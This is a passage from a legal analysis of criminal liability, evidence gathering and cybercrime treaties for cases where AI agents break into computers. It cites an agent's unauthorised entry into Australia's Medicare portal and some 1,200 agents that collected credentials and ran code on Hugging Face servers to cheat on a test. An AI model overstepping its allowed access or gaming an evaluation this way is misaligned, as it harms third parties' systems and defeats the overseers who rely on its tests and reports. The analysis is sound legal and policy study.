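On a charge of reckless damage, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the accused must still have entered the computer intentionally. The charge therefore fits badly when a company's agent strays, even if the company tested it recklessly. Michael Zweiback, the former cybercrime prosecutor, may still be right that the Justice Department has statutes for a company that tests its agents recklessly.

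The nearest precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), also involves software that went further than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the early internet. He argued that he had never meant to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute then required intent only for the access, not for the damage. Morris had designed the worm to guess passwords and exploit flaws so that it could enter machines where he had no account. Someone who asks an agent for public health statistics has no plan to break into a computer, so the case helps prosecutors only if they can first show that a person wanted an intrusion.

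The original 1984 law punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Two years later Congress raised the standard to "intentionally" for the offence of obtaining information, because it did not want to punish people who accessed someone else's files by mistake.

The Justice Department's charging policy makes fault even harder to prove. Prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, why it was not allowed, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. The department could change this policy without Congress. While it stands, an American charge over the Medicare portal would need someone at OpenAI who knew on 19 June what the agent was doing there and why Services Australia had not permitted it, but OpenAI's security team recorded the breach almost two months later.

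### The Australian and British offences

Australian prosecutors would have much the same trouble. For unauthorised access to restricted data, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code requires that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Section 477.2, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires the accused to have known that a modification was unauthorised, but only to have been reckless about whether it would impair data. The Code defines recklessness as awareness of a substantial risk that is unjustifiable to take, so a manager who carelessly never thought about the risk was not reckless.

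Britain's basic hacking offence likewise requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and the international cybercrime treaties define hacking as an intentional act. An operator in any of these countries who honestly did not know that an agent had entered someone's computer would have a good defence to the ordinary hacking charges.

The defence may fail once the operator finds out, for example if the Canadian programmer wakes in the night, sees that the agent is inside the French clinic's records and goes back to bed. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the danger by accident and then knowingly left it to spread. By the same reasoning, a deployer who knowingly leaves an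 intruding agent running would be responsible for what the agent did next. OpenAI's published account differs because its staff made the connection to the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had disclosed it.

### The dispute over the companies' state of mind

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted by Johnson).

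Ohm is right about the acts. If an employee had collected other people's credentials and run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, prosecutors would have little left to prove. But replacing the agent with an employee also adds a human mind. An employee who wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on would have recorded a guilty state of mind, which American law would attribute to the employer. Here an agent produced those words, and perhaps nobody at the company had thought them. Ohm seems to accept this, since according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he also told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

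Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under the present statute. Kiran Raj, the former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to break into anything. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a gap in present law because an agent could do what would be a crime for a person and leave nobody liable.

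Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organisation to suffer such an incident could say it hadn't known what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he said, no organisation could say that.

The argument depends on when the harm happened. The Medicare breach took place in June, before the issue became public in July, so OpenAI could still claim to have been surprised. It had seen agents reach the internet during tests in late May, but reaching the internet is quite different from breaking into other people's computers. The same claim would be much less convincing from an AI company whose agent hacked a stranger in December 2026.

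A company could also be practically certain that its agents would hack someone, without knowing who or when. Suppose that one agent run in a hundred million ends in a break-in and a company starts a billion runs. It should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 22,000. Under the Australian Code, a person intends a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a bold prosecutor could argue that these figures meet that test.

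Courts would probably resist using Kajunju's point to prove knowledge, because they normally ask what the accused knew about the particular act on trial. Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, but nobody charges them with intentional killing. Kajunju's point supports recklessness much better, because a company that has seen several break-ins and gives its next agent the same freedom is aware of a substantial risk. But recklessness about access isn't enough under any of the three countries' ordinary hacking offences.

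The officials who would decide whether to bring charges have been cautious or vague. Kash Patel, the FBI director, wanted to concentrate on people who build models for crime, and said the bureau couldn't punish people who had built something lawfully before a criminal altered it. That is fair, but in the 2026 incidents no criminal altered anything. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, told reporters only that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not specify what would happen if they didn't.

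### Borrowing fault from older doctrines

Criminal law has long dealt with people who act through others, and prosecutors might try to extend those rules to software.

**Innocent agency.** In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, because the child was an innocent agent whose act counted as the mother's. She hadn't planned for it to happen that way, so the doctrine might also cover harm that an AI agent causes in an unplanned way. But it transfers only the act, and prosecutors must still prove that whoever set events in motion intended the harm. An AI agent's lack of personhood is no great obstacle, since a court can treat software as a tool and its user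 as the person who acted. The main obstacle is that no person may have intended the harm.

An accessory is someone who encourages or helps another person to commit a crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, considers whether an AI could be one. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had called his plan "very wise". A human friend who said that would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. The chatbot could not be guilty, because it was not a legal person and had no guilty mind in law.

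For a deployer the roles are reversed, because the agent does the act and the human helps. Treating the deployer as an accessory fails for the same reason. Software cannot commit an offence, so the deployer has no offence to be an accessory to. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor guided a driver who reversed into two pedestrians. The driver was not guilty of careless driving, so the English court held that the conductor could not be guilty of helping him commit it. Conspiracy fails too, because it needs an agreement between people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 by 葉's account, left messages for one another, but in law those messages were not an agreement.

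Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts sometimes treat people who avoided learning the truth as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The accused must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The doctrine applies equally to cases involving software because it concerns only what the human thought. A company that suspected its agents of breaking into websites and switched off the logs to avoid finding out would face a serious risk of liability. In July, OpenAI's managers misunderstood what their colleagues had seen, which looks like a failure of communication. Its staff later searched billions of old runs for incidents, which is close to the opposite of wilful blindness. Even where the doctrine applies, it establishes only knowledge,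 so a prosecutor would still have to argue that knowing about the access was equivalent to intending it.

American federal courts attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case in which a railway's staff had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The rule does not cover the acts of an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor, in the legal sense, an agent. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Prosecutors therefore cannot use the rule without a guilty human.

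Prosecutors might try to prove fault by combining what several people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed the jury to add together different employees' knowledge, so the bank could not escape liability just because no single employee knew everything. At OpenAI, one team knew that agents were reaching the internet, and other staff knew that the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Together, these facts might show that the company knew of a risk. They do not show that it intended to enter Hugging Face's servers, and courts have been far less willing to combine different employees' states of mind to establish intent than to establish knowledge.

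### Australia's corporate culture rule

Part 2.5 of the Australian Criminal Code goes further than the American rule. A company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of its board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. "Corporate culture" includes policies, rules and practices across the company or in the part where the activity took place.

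For the Medicare portal, prosecutors would start with OpenAI's staff, because the Code attributes an employee's acts to the company if the employee was doing their job. Staff who built and started the agent arguably caused the access, in the Code's broad sense of causing, so prosecutors would not need to treat the software as an employee. To prove fault, they would point to how OpenAI ran the agent: without the usual safeguards, on the open internet, and with nobody watching closely enough to notice an intrusion for weeks.

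The rule suits this kind of case because it does not require a named manager with a guilty mind. But the company must have permitted "the commission of the offence", and OpenAI would argue that nobody committed one, since no employee intended the access or knew of it. It would also argue that lax supervision of software is different from a culture that tolerates hacking, and would cite its searches and disclosures. Prosecutors have seldom relied on the culture provisions, so there is little case law to settle these questions. A conviction seems possible but unlikely on the public facts.

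Another section of Part 2.5 allows prosecutors to prove negligence from a company's conduct as a whole, including poor supervision or a failure to pass information to the right people. OpenAI's conduct over the summer fits that description fairly well, but negligence is not a fault element of the hacking offences.

When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company would not face criminal penalties over the incident.

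### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October that would amend the CFAA to cover AI agents. It has separate tests for operators, who are deployers in the terms used here, and developers. As 葉 summarises it:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

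Liability would be both criminal and civil, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives could go to jail.

Victims would rely mainly on the developer test. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which a jury can judge from documents and expert evidence without guessing at anyone's intentions. The operator test is much more lenient. The Canadian programmer who left an agent running overnight would probably not be liable under it, having had no idea that the agent would do any damage, so the French clinic would do best to sue the company that built the model.

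It is not entirely clear how demanding the developer test would be. According to Roll Call, Hawley says AI firms would be liable for "reckless design" and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, whereas "should have known" is a negligence standard, which punishes people for what they failed to notice. American criminal law rarely sends people to prison for negligence, and defence lawyers would fight hard over the difference.

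Bailey told Johnson that hacking laws are supposed to be "technology neutral", and he doubted that changing the statute to cover these hacks would help. A special rule for AI agents would also have to define them, and it might be unclear whether the definition covered a programmer's automated script.

Any capable model can now do some hacking, so the bill's test of what the developer knew would exclude very few companies, and liability would depend on safeguards. That would be a problem for developers who publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter a model, because users can remove the safeguards. It could also be a problem for safety testing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and a law that punished this without considering how well the test was contained could discourage useful measurement.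 Judges could avoid this by treating the containment as the safeguard.

Many Republicans oppose new rules because they want to keep up with China, a need that Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed at the hearing. Making both operators and developers liable does not settle how much blame each should bear when both contributed to the harm. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that the question "remains unsettled" in existing law.

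### Australia's rapid review

The Australian government released 18 recommendations on 10 November from the review that Albanese had ordered in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the work with several agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia. The government accepted all 18 but did not publish the report behind them, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

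Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consult the federal police and other agencies and consider two criminal law options, which could be combined. One is penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" with new duties on AI companies. The other is a failure-to-prevent offence, which an organisation commits by lacking reasonable safeguards against a specified wrong. Under the wording that Information Age quotes, a company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in "harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable steps against the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was dangerous.

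Britain introduced an offence of this kind for bribery in 2010, and Australia followed in 2024. Under the Australian version, a company is guilty if an associate, such as an employee or contractor, bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. That offence still requires a person to have committed bribery. The AI proposal would instead cover "harmful conduct" by a model, so a company could be guilty even if no person had committed a crime or intended the harm.

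The government has not said what "harmful conduct" means. It could include an intrusion that stole nothing or a false statement that ruined someone's business, or it could be limited to harm above some threshold. Under the bribery offence, the company has to prove that its procedures were adequate, but the AI proposal seems to make the lack of reasonable steps part of the crime. Prosecutors would then have to prove it from records held by the company. The proposal also covers only developers. A firm that took another company's model, removed its restrictions and deployed it would not commit the offence, though the model's developer might have to defend itself. If a security firm misconfigured a test of another company's model and the model broke into a stranger's website, the model's developer would be the potential defendant.

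The offence would apply to a company, so the punishment would usually be a fine. According to Bot Mutiny, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

There is also a tension with two other recommendations. Recommendation 3 is for the government to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Recommendation 4 is to protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as existing rules restrict how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber attacks. Australia knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it. Allowing such reports to be used for convictions would lead companies' lawyers to want to say as little as possible, but ruling that out would deprive prosecutors of their best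 evidence. A workable compromise would be to protect prompt reports and treat concealment as the serious crime.

Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, including duties to manage serious risks, allow independent testing and quickly notify the government of incidents. Albanese would not say whether the June breach would have violated these rules. Recommendation 8 only asks officials to consider options, so the failure-to-prevent offence may never reach the bill. If it does, it would be a world first, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

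### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to prove a fault element. Krook argues for it because of the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers cannot predict or control them. In Krook's simplest scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful objective and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, which is close to what happened at the Medicare portal.

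He proposes dividing liability by role. Users, and people whom agents hire through online labour platforms to do physical jobs, would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI system's guardrails would commit an offence based on intent. Developers would have corporate governance duties and face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. He rejects making the AI itself criminally responsible because he considers it impractical.

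One objection to convicting users for their agents' acts is that it would punish people who did nothing wrong. Krook's own account of the responsibility gap is that users cannot predict what their agents will do, which weakens the case for convicting them. Limiting users' liability to risks that are common knowledge helps, but it leaves open whose knowledge counts. Every AI company now knows that an agent with open internet access may break into a computer system, but a freelance programmer may not know this.

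Legislatures have accepted this sort of liability before, including for animals. Under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence even if the owner had no idea it was dangerous. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison when he told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for not locking its cage. The Court of Appeal limited the rule for dogs in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), where police broke down a man's front door and his pit bull ran out and attacked them. The court quashed his conviction because he had done nothing to let the dog out. A strict offence for AI agents would presumably need the same limit, so that a deployer would not be guilty if a thief stole the agent and ran it.

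American courts have also allowed strict criminal liability for company executives, but mostly where the penalties were small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 because rats had got into a food warehouse. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed to the Senate limiting strict liability to cyber incidents involving AI that cause serious injury or death. That limit would exclude all the 2026 break-ins described so far.

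Australian law already has a milder form of strict liability that might suit agents better. Under the Criminal Code, a person accused of a strict liability offence can rely on a reasonable mistake of fact. A company can do so only if the employee concerned made such a mistake and the company proves it took due care to prevent the conduct. Staff at Irregular, the security firm, believed the models in their hacking exercise had no internet connection. The company would be acquitted if it could show that it had checked this, but would probably be convicted if nobody had tested the connection before the exercise.

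## Cybercrime treaties and requests for evidence abroad

A company holds most of the records that would show what its staff checked and knew. To get OpenAI's records on the Medicare portal, Australian police would need help from the American government, the company, or both.

Governments have written two general treaties for such cases. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 has been in force for more than two decades. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is not yet in force.

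### What the Budapest Convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, that works on human rights and the rule of law. Non-member countries can join its cybercrime treaty, as the United States and Australia have. The treaty had 81 parties in September 2025, and Papua New Guinea had joined by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

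Each party to the treaty promises to write certain offences and police powers into its national law, and to use those powers to help other parties' investigations as well as its own. The treaty has no court, and nobody can be charged under it directly.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires each party to criminalise accessing a computer without right, interfering with data or systems, and computer fraud, in each case "when committed intentionally". A party may narrow the access offence, for example by requiring that the intruder got past security measures. It may also go further than the treaty and punish reckless or careless hacking, but it does not have to.

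The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty briefly discusses software that gathers information by itself. It gives the example of "bots" that compare prices on shopping sites without the sites' permission, and explains that the fraud offence is not meant to cover them. That remark would help an agent's operator only against a fraud charge, and it does not excuse a program that goes on to run commands on the shop's server.

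Each party must also claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory. Unless it opts out, it must do the same for offences on its ships and aircraft and for some offences by its nationals abroad. Its police must have the power to order a company to preserve data quickly, make a person hand data over, and search computers. These powers, and the duty to help other parties collect electronic evidence, apply to any crime that involves such evidence. If Australia created its failure-to-prevent offence for AI companies, other parties would not have to copy it, but Australia could still ask them for the evidence.

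The treaty has influenced many countries that never joined. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* gives the Council's estimate that 134 states had criminal laws largely in line with the treaty by the end of 2025.

### Article 12 and the "natural person"

Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, each party must be able to hold a company liable when "any natural person" (a human being) with a leading position in it commits one of the treaty's offences for its benefit. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reproduces this wording in *COE Convention*. The company must also be liable when poor supervision by a leading person made it possible for someone more junior to commit the offence.

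The supervision rule looks promising for cases like the Medicare portal. According to the Council of Europe, failure to supervise includes failing to take "appropriate and reasonable measures" against crimes by the company's people, and what is reasonable depends on factors such as the size of the business and its industry's best practice.

The same commentary refers to crimes by an "employee or agent", but "agent" there means a person whom the company has authorised to act for it, and the text of Article 12 again specifies a natural person. The article therefore does not cover an intrusion by an AI agent, however badly the company supervised the software.

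Even if a court read the word broadly, the other conditions would still cause problems. There must be an offence, which under the treaty requires intent, and it must benefit the company. The Medicare agent was at least looking for figures that OpenAI's researchers wanted, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were cheating on a test, which spoiled OpenAI's measurement.

According to the commentary, Article 12 does not make a service provider liable merely because a customer or user committed a crime on its system. A company that sells access to an AI agent would fall under the article only if its own people took part in the crime.

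Article 12 sets a minimum, and a party can satisfy it with criminal, civil or administrative liability. Australia's corporate culture rule goes further in some respects, and the treaty would not stop a legislature from punishing companies for what their software does.

The committee that oversees the treaty has a working group on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists criminal intent, criminal liability and negligence among the issues raised by offences committed by means of AI systems, and raises the question of whether current law has gaps. Under the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026), the group was to deliver its final study to the committee's October 2026 meeting. Its options include guidance notes, which can advise governments on how to interpret the existing treaty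 but cannot make software count as a natural person.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia proposed a global treaty partly because it disliked the Budapest Convention, and early drafts covered vaguely defined "extremism". The agreed treaty is much closer to the Budapest Convention. Its definition of illegal access, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), is almost the same as Budapest's and also applies only "when committed intentionally".

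Its rule on companies is looser. Article 18 requires each state to establish the liability of legal persons, such as companies, "for participation in the offences", in line with its own legal principles. It does not mention a leading person, a benefit to the company or a failure of supervision. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) reports that critics worry the article lacks the Budapest treaty's express requirement of criminal intent.

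An agent's act fits Article 18 a little better, but still imperfectly, because a company can participate only in an offence, and the offences require intent. A state whose law can attribute intention to a company as a whole, as Australia's can, might bring an agent's intrusion within the article, but a state that always requires a guilty employee could not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records Viet Nam's declaration that companies will face criminal liability only as far as its own criminal code provides. It also records a reservation by Azerbaijan, where access will be criminal only if the intruder infringes security measures and means to obtain data or has some other dishonest or criminal purpose. If the Medicare portal's entry point was open, the intrusion would probably not be a crime in Azerbaijan.

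The UN treaty gives victims' states slightly broader grounds for jurisdiction. A state may claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals or the state itself, as well as offences committed on its territory. An intrusion into a government website would qualify as an offence against the state, wherever the server was.

The Budapest Convention requires countries to share electronic evidence of any crime, while the UN treaty requires this only for its own listed offences and "serious crime", which means crime punishable by at least four years in prison. A failure-to-prevent offence that only companies could commit, and that carried only a fine, would not meet that definition.

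#### Who has joined

By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Convention and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified it, the last of them in April. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have signed. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Germany, India, Indonesia and Norway signed between June and September.

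The United States has not signed the UN cybercrime treaty. In October 2025 the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty" (The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries in signing UN cybercrime*). Its absence matters more than any other country's because American companies hold so much of the data that foreign police want. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote one organisation's prediction that without American participation the treaty's operational value "will be close to zero". The prediction is even more plausible for cases involving AI agents, since American companies run many of the most widely used ones.

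China, India and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention. All three have signed the UN treaty, and Russia's government planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*. Even if all three ratified the treaty, it would not help an American investigator unless the United States joined too. Japan and South Korea had not signed it by the end of September.

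#### The human-rights dispute

Rights groups fear the UN treaty will help authoritarian governments pursue their critics. Its surveillance powers cover crimes well beyond hacking, and a state could ask another for the data of a journalist or opposition figure it accuses of a serious crime. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told The Record that the treaty would justify "cyber authoritarianism at home and transnational repression across borders". Technology companies worry that it will criminalise legitimate security research.

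Supporters reply that the treaty has more safeguards than earlier UN crime conventions. Article 6 rules out reading it as permission to suppress human rights, and Article 24 makes police powers subject to proportionality. According to CDE Almería's *Fighting cybercrime*, the EU's position is that a state may refuse to cooperate if it thinks a request is politically motivated or would lead to rights violations. The Council of Europe's cybercrime staff called the treaty a "narrow criminal justice treaty" that is largely consistent with the Budapest Convention.

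Both sides describe the treaty accurately. The right to refuse protects a dissident whose data is in Sweden, because Swedish officials will use it, but it does little for one whose data is in a country friendly to the requesting government. Article 24 also leaves the details of the safeguards to each state's domestic law. The two treaties are worded fairly similarly on this point, so the stronger objection is about who will apply them.

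The objection about research is the one that matters in practice to people who test AI agents. The treaty expressly protects authorised security testing in its article on hacking tools, but its article on illegal access has no such exception. A tester whose agent leaves the permitted network would have to argue that they lacked intent.

#### Proposals for AI offences

States are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the drafts. China wants to criminalise the intentional spreading of false information with AI, and to make some service providers liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia proposes a much longer list of offences,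 including the criminal use of AI and a catch-all for other intentional, unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems.

The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants proof that both the convention and other international frameworks leave a real gap. Anjum and Abdalla also favor restraint, because the convention is technology-neutral and can already cover crimes people commit with AI.

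The technology-neutral wording of cybercrime treaties covers a user who tells an agent to hack. It does not cover an agent that strays without orders, because the offences require human intent. The Chinese and Russian proposals on AI would not fill that gap, as they concern people who set out to misuse the technology. China's "should have known" test for providers comes closest, but it still assumes that somebody else is committing a crime.

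### The records a prosecutor needs

The treaties help only if investigators can name the records they want, because officials in the other country will usually turn down a demand for everything. In an agent case the list would include:

- the prompts, meaning the task that staff gave the agent and any standing instructions
- the action log, with the time of every command, web request and file transfer
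- the exact version of the model, its safeguards, and the tools and network access it had
- monitoring alerts, with a record of who saw them and when
- staff messages about the agent's behaviour before and after the incident

The action log proves what happened, especially if its times match the victim's server records. In the Medicare case, it could also settle whether the agent only followed the site's own links. The prompts are the best evidence of what a person intended. The alerts and messages show what people knew, which matters most if the charge depends on recklessness.

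Investigators need to know the model version so that an expert can run the same agent again. A single rerun proves little because a model can behave differently each time, but a hundred reruns would show whether the break-in was a fluke or something the company should have expected. Companies withdraw old models, so investigators should request a preserved copy or supervised access to one. The agent's recorded reasoning is also useful, but investigators should treat it with some caution because researchers have found that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what drove its output.

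Most countries have no general rule on how long a company must keep these records. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and would not normally include a research agent. Otherwise companies set their own periods. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy was to delete its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days for business customers who used its models through their own software. Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its rules.

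The Medicare case shows how easily evidence could be lost. OpenAI recorded the breach almost eight weeks after it happened. The logs survived because they came from the company's own runs, which it had kept and could search. If a customer had been running the agent under the 30-day rule, the abuse-monitoring logs would have been deleted more than three weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach.

A court can stop routine deletion. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted it for their copyright lawsuit. But someone must know there is a case before they can ask for such an order. Evidence is even harder to preserve in the case of the Canadian programmer who runs an agent on a home computer, since the only full log may be on a disk that the programmer can wipe.

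### From Canberra to an American company

If OpenAI refused to give Australian police its internal records, the police would have to request them through mutual legal assistance. The request would pass through about half a dozen people or agencies.

The Australian Federal Police would start by asking for the records to be preserved. Each party to the Budapest Convention must have a contact point available 24 hours a day, and Australia's could send the request to its American counterpart. Under the Convention, preservation lasts at least 60 days to give Australia time to send a full request for the records, and it continues while American officials consider that request.

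The police would then draft the request with the Attorney-General's Department in Canberra, since only the attorney-general or a delegate can send one. The request has to describe the facts, the suspected offence and the records sought, and explain why the records are relevant. A 1997 treaty between the two countries governs the process. The Budapest Convention leaves such treaties in place and provides rules mainly for states that don't have one.

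In Washington, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs would check the request against American law and might send it back for more detail. Once satisfied, it would pass the request to a federal prosecutor, who could apply to a judge for the necessary orders under a 2009 statute. A subpoena is usually enough for a company's own business records, such as its research agent's log. For the content of a customer's stored messages, the prosecutor needs a warrant, which requires "probable cause" to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. Foreign police are often unfamiliar with that standard, and requests for content often stall at this step.

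OpenAI could hand over the records, negotiate, or ask the judge to limit the order. It could object that the demand was too broad or would expose trade secrets or legal advice. It could not refuse by arguing that the records might incriminate it, because American law gives that privilege to people, not companies.

The records would return through the same offices, with a certificate from someone at the company explaining how it made and kept them. Australia's Foreign Evidence Act allows a court to admit material obtained this way, although the defence could still challenge its accuracy. Australia could generally use the records only for the case described in the request.

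#### Grounds for refusal

The United States can refuse a request for evidence that concerns a political offence, or one that would damage its security or similar essential interests. It can also refuse if it believes the real purpose is to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality or political opinions. States may sometimes require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, but that rule causes more trouble in extradition.

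An Australian request about the Medicare portal is clearly not political persecution, but the "essential interests" ground for refusal is harder to rule out. Details of an unreleased model's hacking abilities could be sensitive, and the American government treats its lead in AI as a strategic matter. It seems unlikely to refuse an ally outright. Officials could instead withhold the most sensitive material or let the request wait behind others, and Australia could do little to hurry them.

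### How long requests take

Most published figures on delay are old. In 2013 a group President Obama had appointed to review American surveillance found that requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average, and some took much longer. In 2014 the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee questioned governments and reported that response times of "six to 24 months" appeared to be the norm, and that investigators abandoned many requests.

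The European Commission also used a figure of ten months in 2018, when it proposed faster rules for the EU. It may have taken that figure from the American group instead of measuring it. By then, the Justice Department had reported that foreign requests for computer records had risen tenfold in a decade. More staff and standard forms have probably helped since, but the number of cases with electronic evidence has also grown.

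At the 2013 average of ten months, a request sent from Canberra in mid-September 2026, just after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, would produce records in about July 2027. A prosecutor could tolerate that delay, but it is a much bigger problem when nobody knows who ran the agent. If the trail led from Australia to a hijacked computer in Brazil, then to a rented server in Finland, then to an account with an American AI company, police might not know they needed the second request until the first one succeeded. Three consecutive requests would take two and a half years, and the AI company might have deleted its logs after the first month.

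Under the Budapest Convention, a state may preserve data for a foreign investigation and find that the communication came through another country. It must then quickly disclose enough routing information to identify the provider there, so that police can ask for preservation in that country without waiting for the first state to process the full request for evidence. This works only while each provider still has its records, and only if each country on the route is a party to the convention.

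### Faster routes and who can use them

#### The contact network

The round-the-clock network is the quickest tool and has the widest membership. The Council of Europe stressed its importance again at the June 2026 meeting. Officials use it to preserve data, give technical advice and help find suspects, but they do not normally obtain the contents of a log through it. The UN treaty would create a similar network, which would include China and Russia if they ratify.

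#### The Australia–US agreement

Since January 2024, Australian authorities have been able to send some orders for data straight to American technology companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows this for countries that reach an agreement with Washington. American law otherwise forbids service providers to give the contents of customers' communications to foreign governments. An independent Australian decision-maker, such as a judge, approves each order.

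Britain made a similar agreement earlier and has used it heavily. The Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that British authorities had sent American companies more than 20,000 orders in the first two years. Nearly all were for live interception rather than stored records.

If a customer in Brazil used an American company's agent to attack an Australian hospital, for example, the agreement would let Australian police order the company to produce the customer's prompts and account details. But the agreement has three limits that matter for the Medicare portal.

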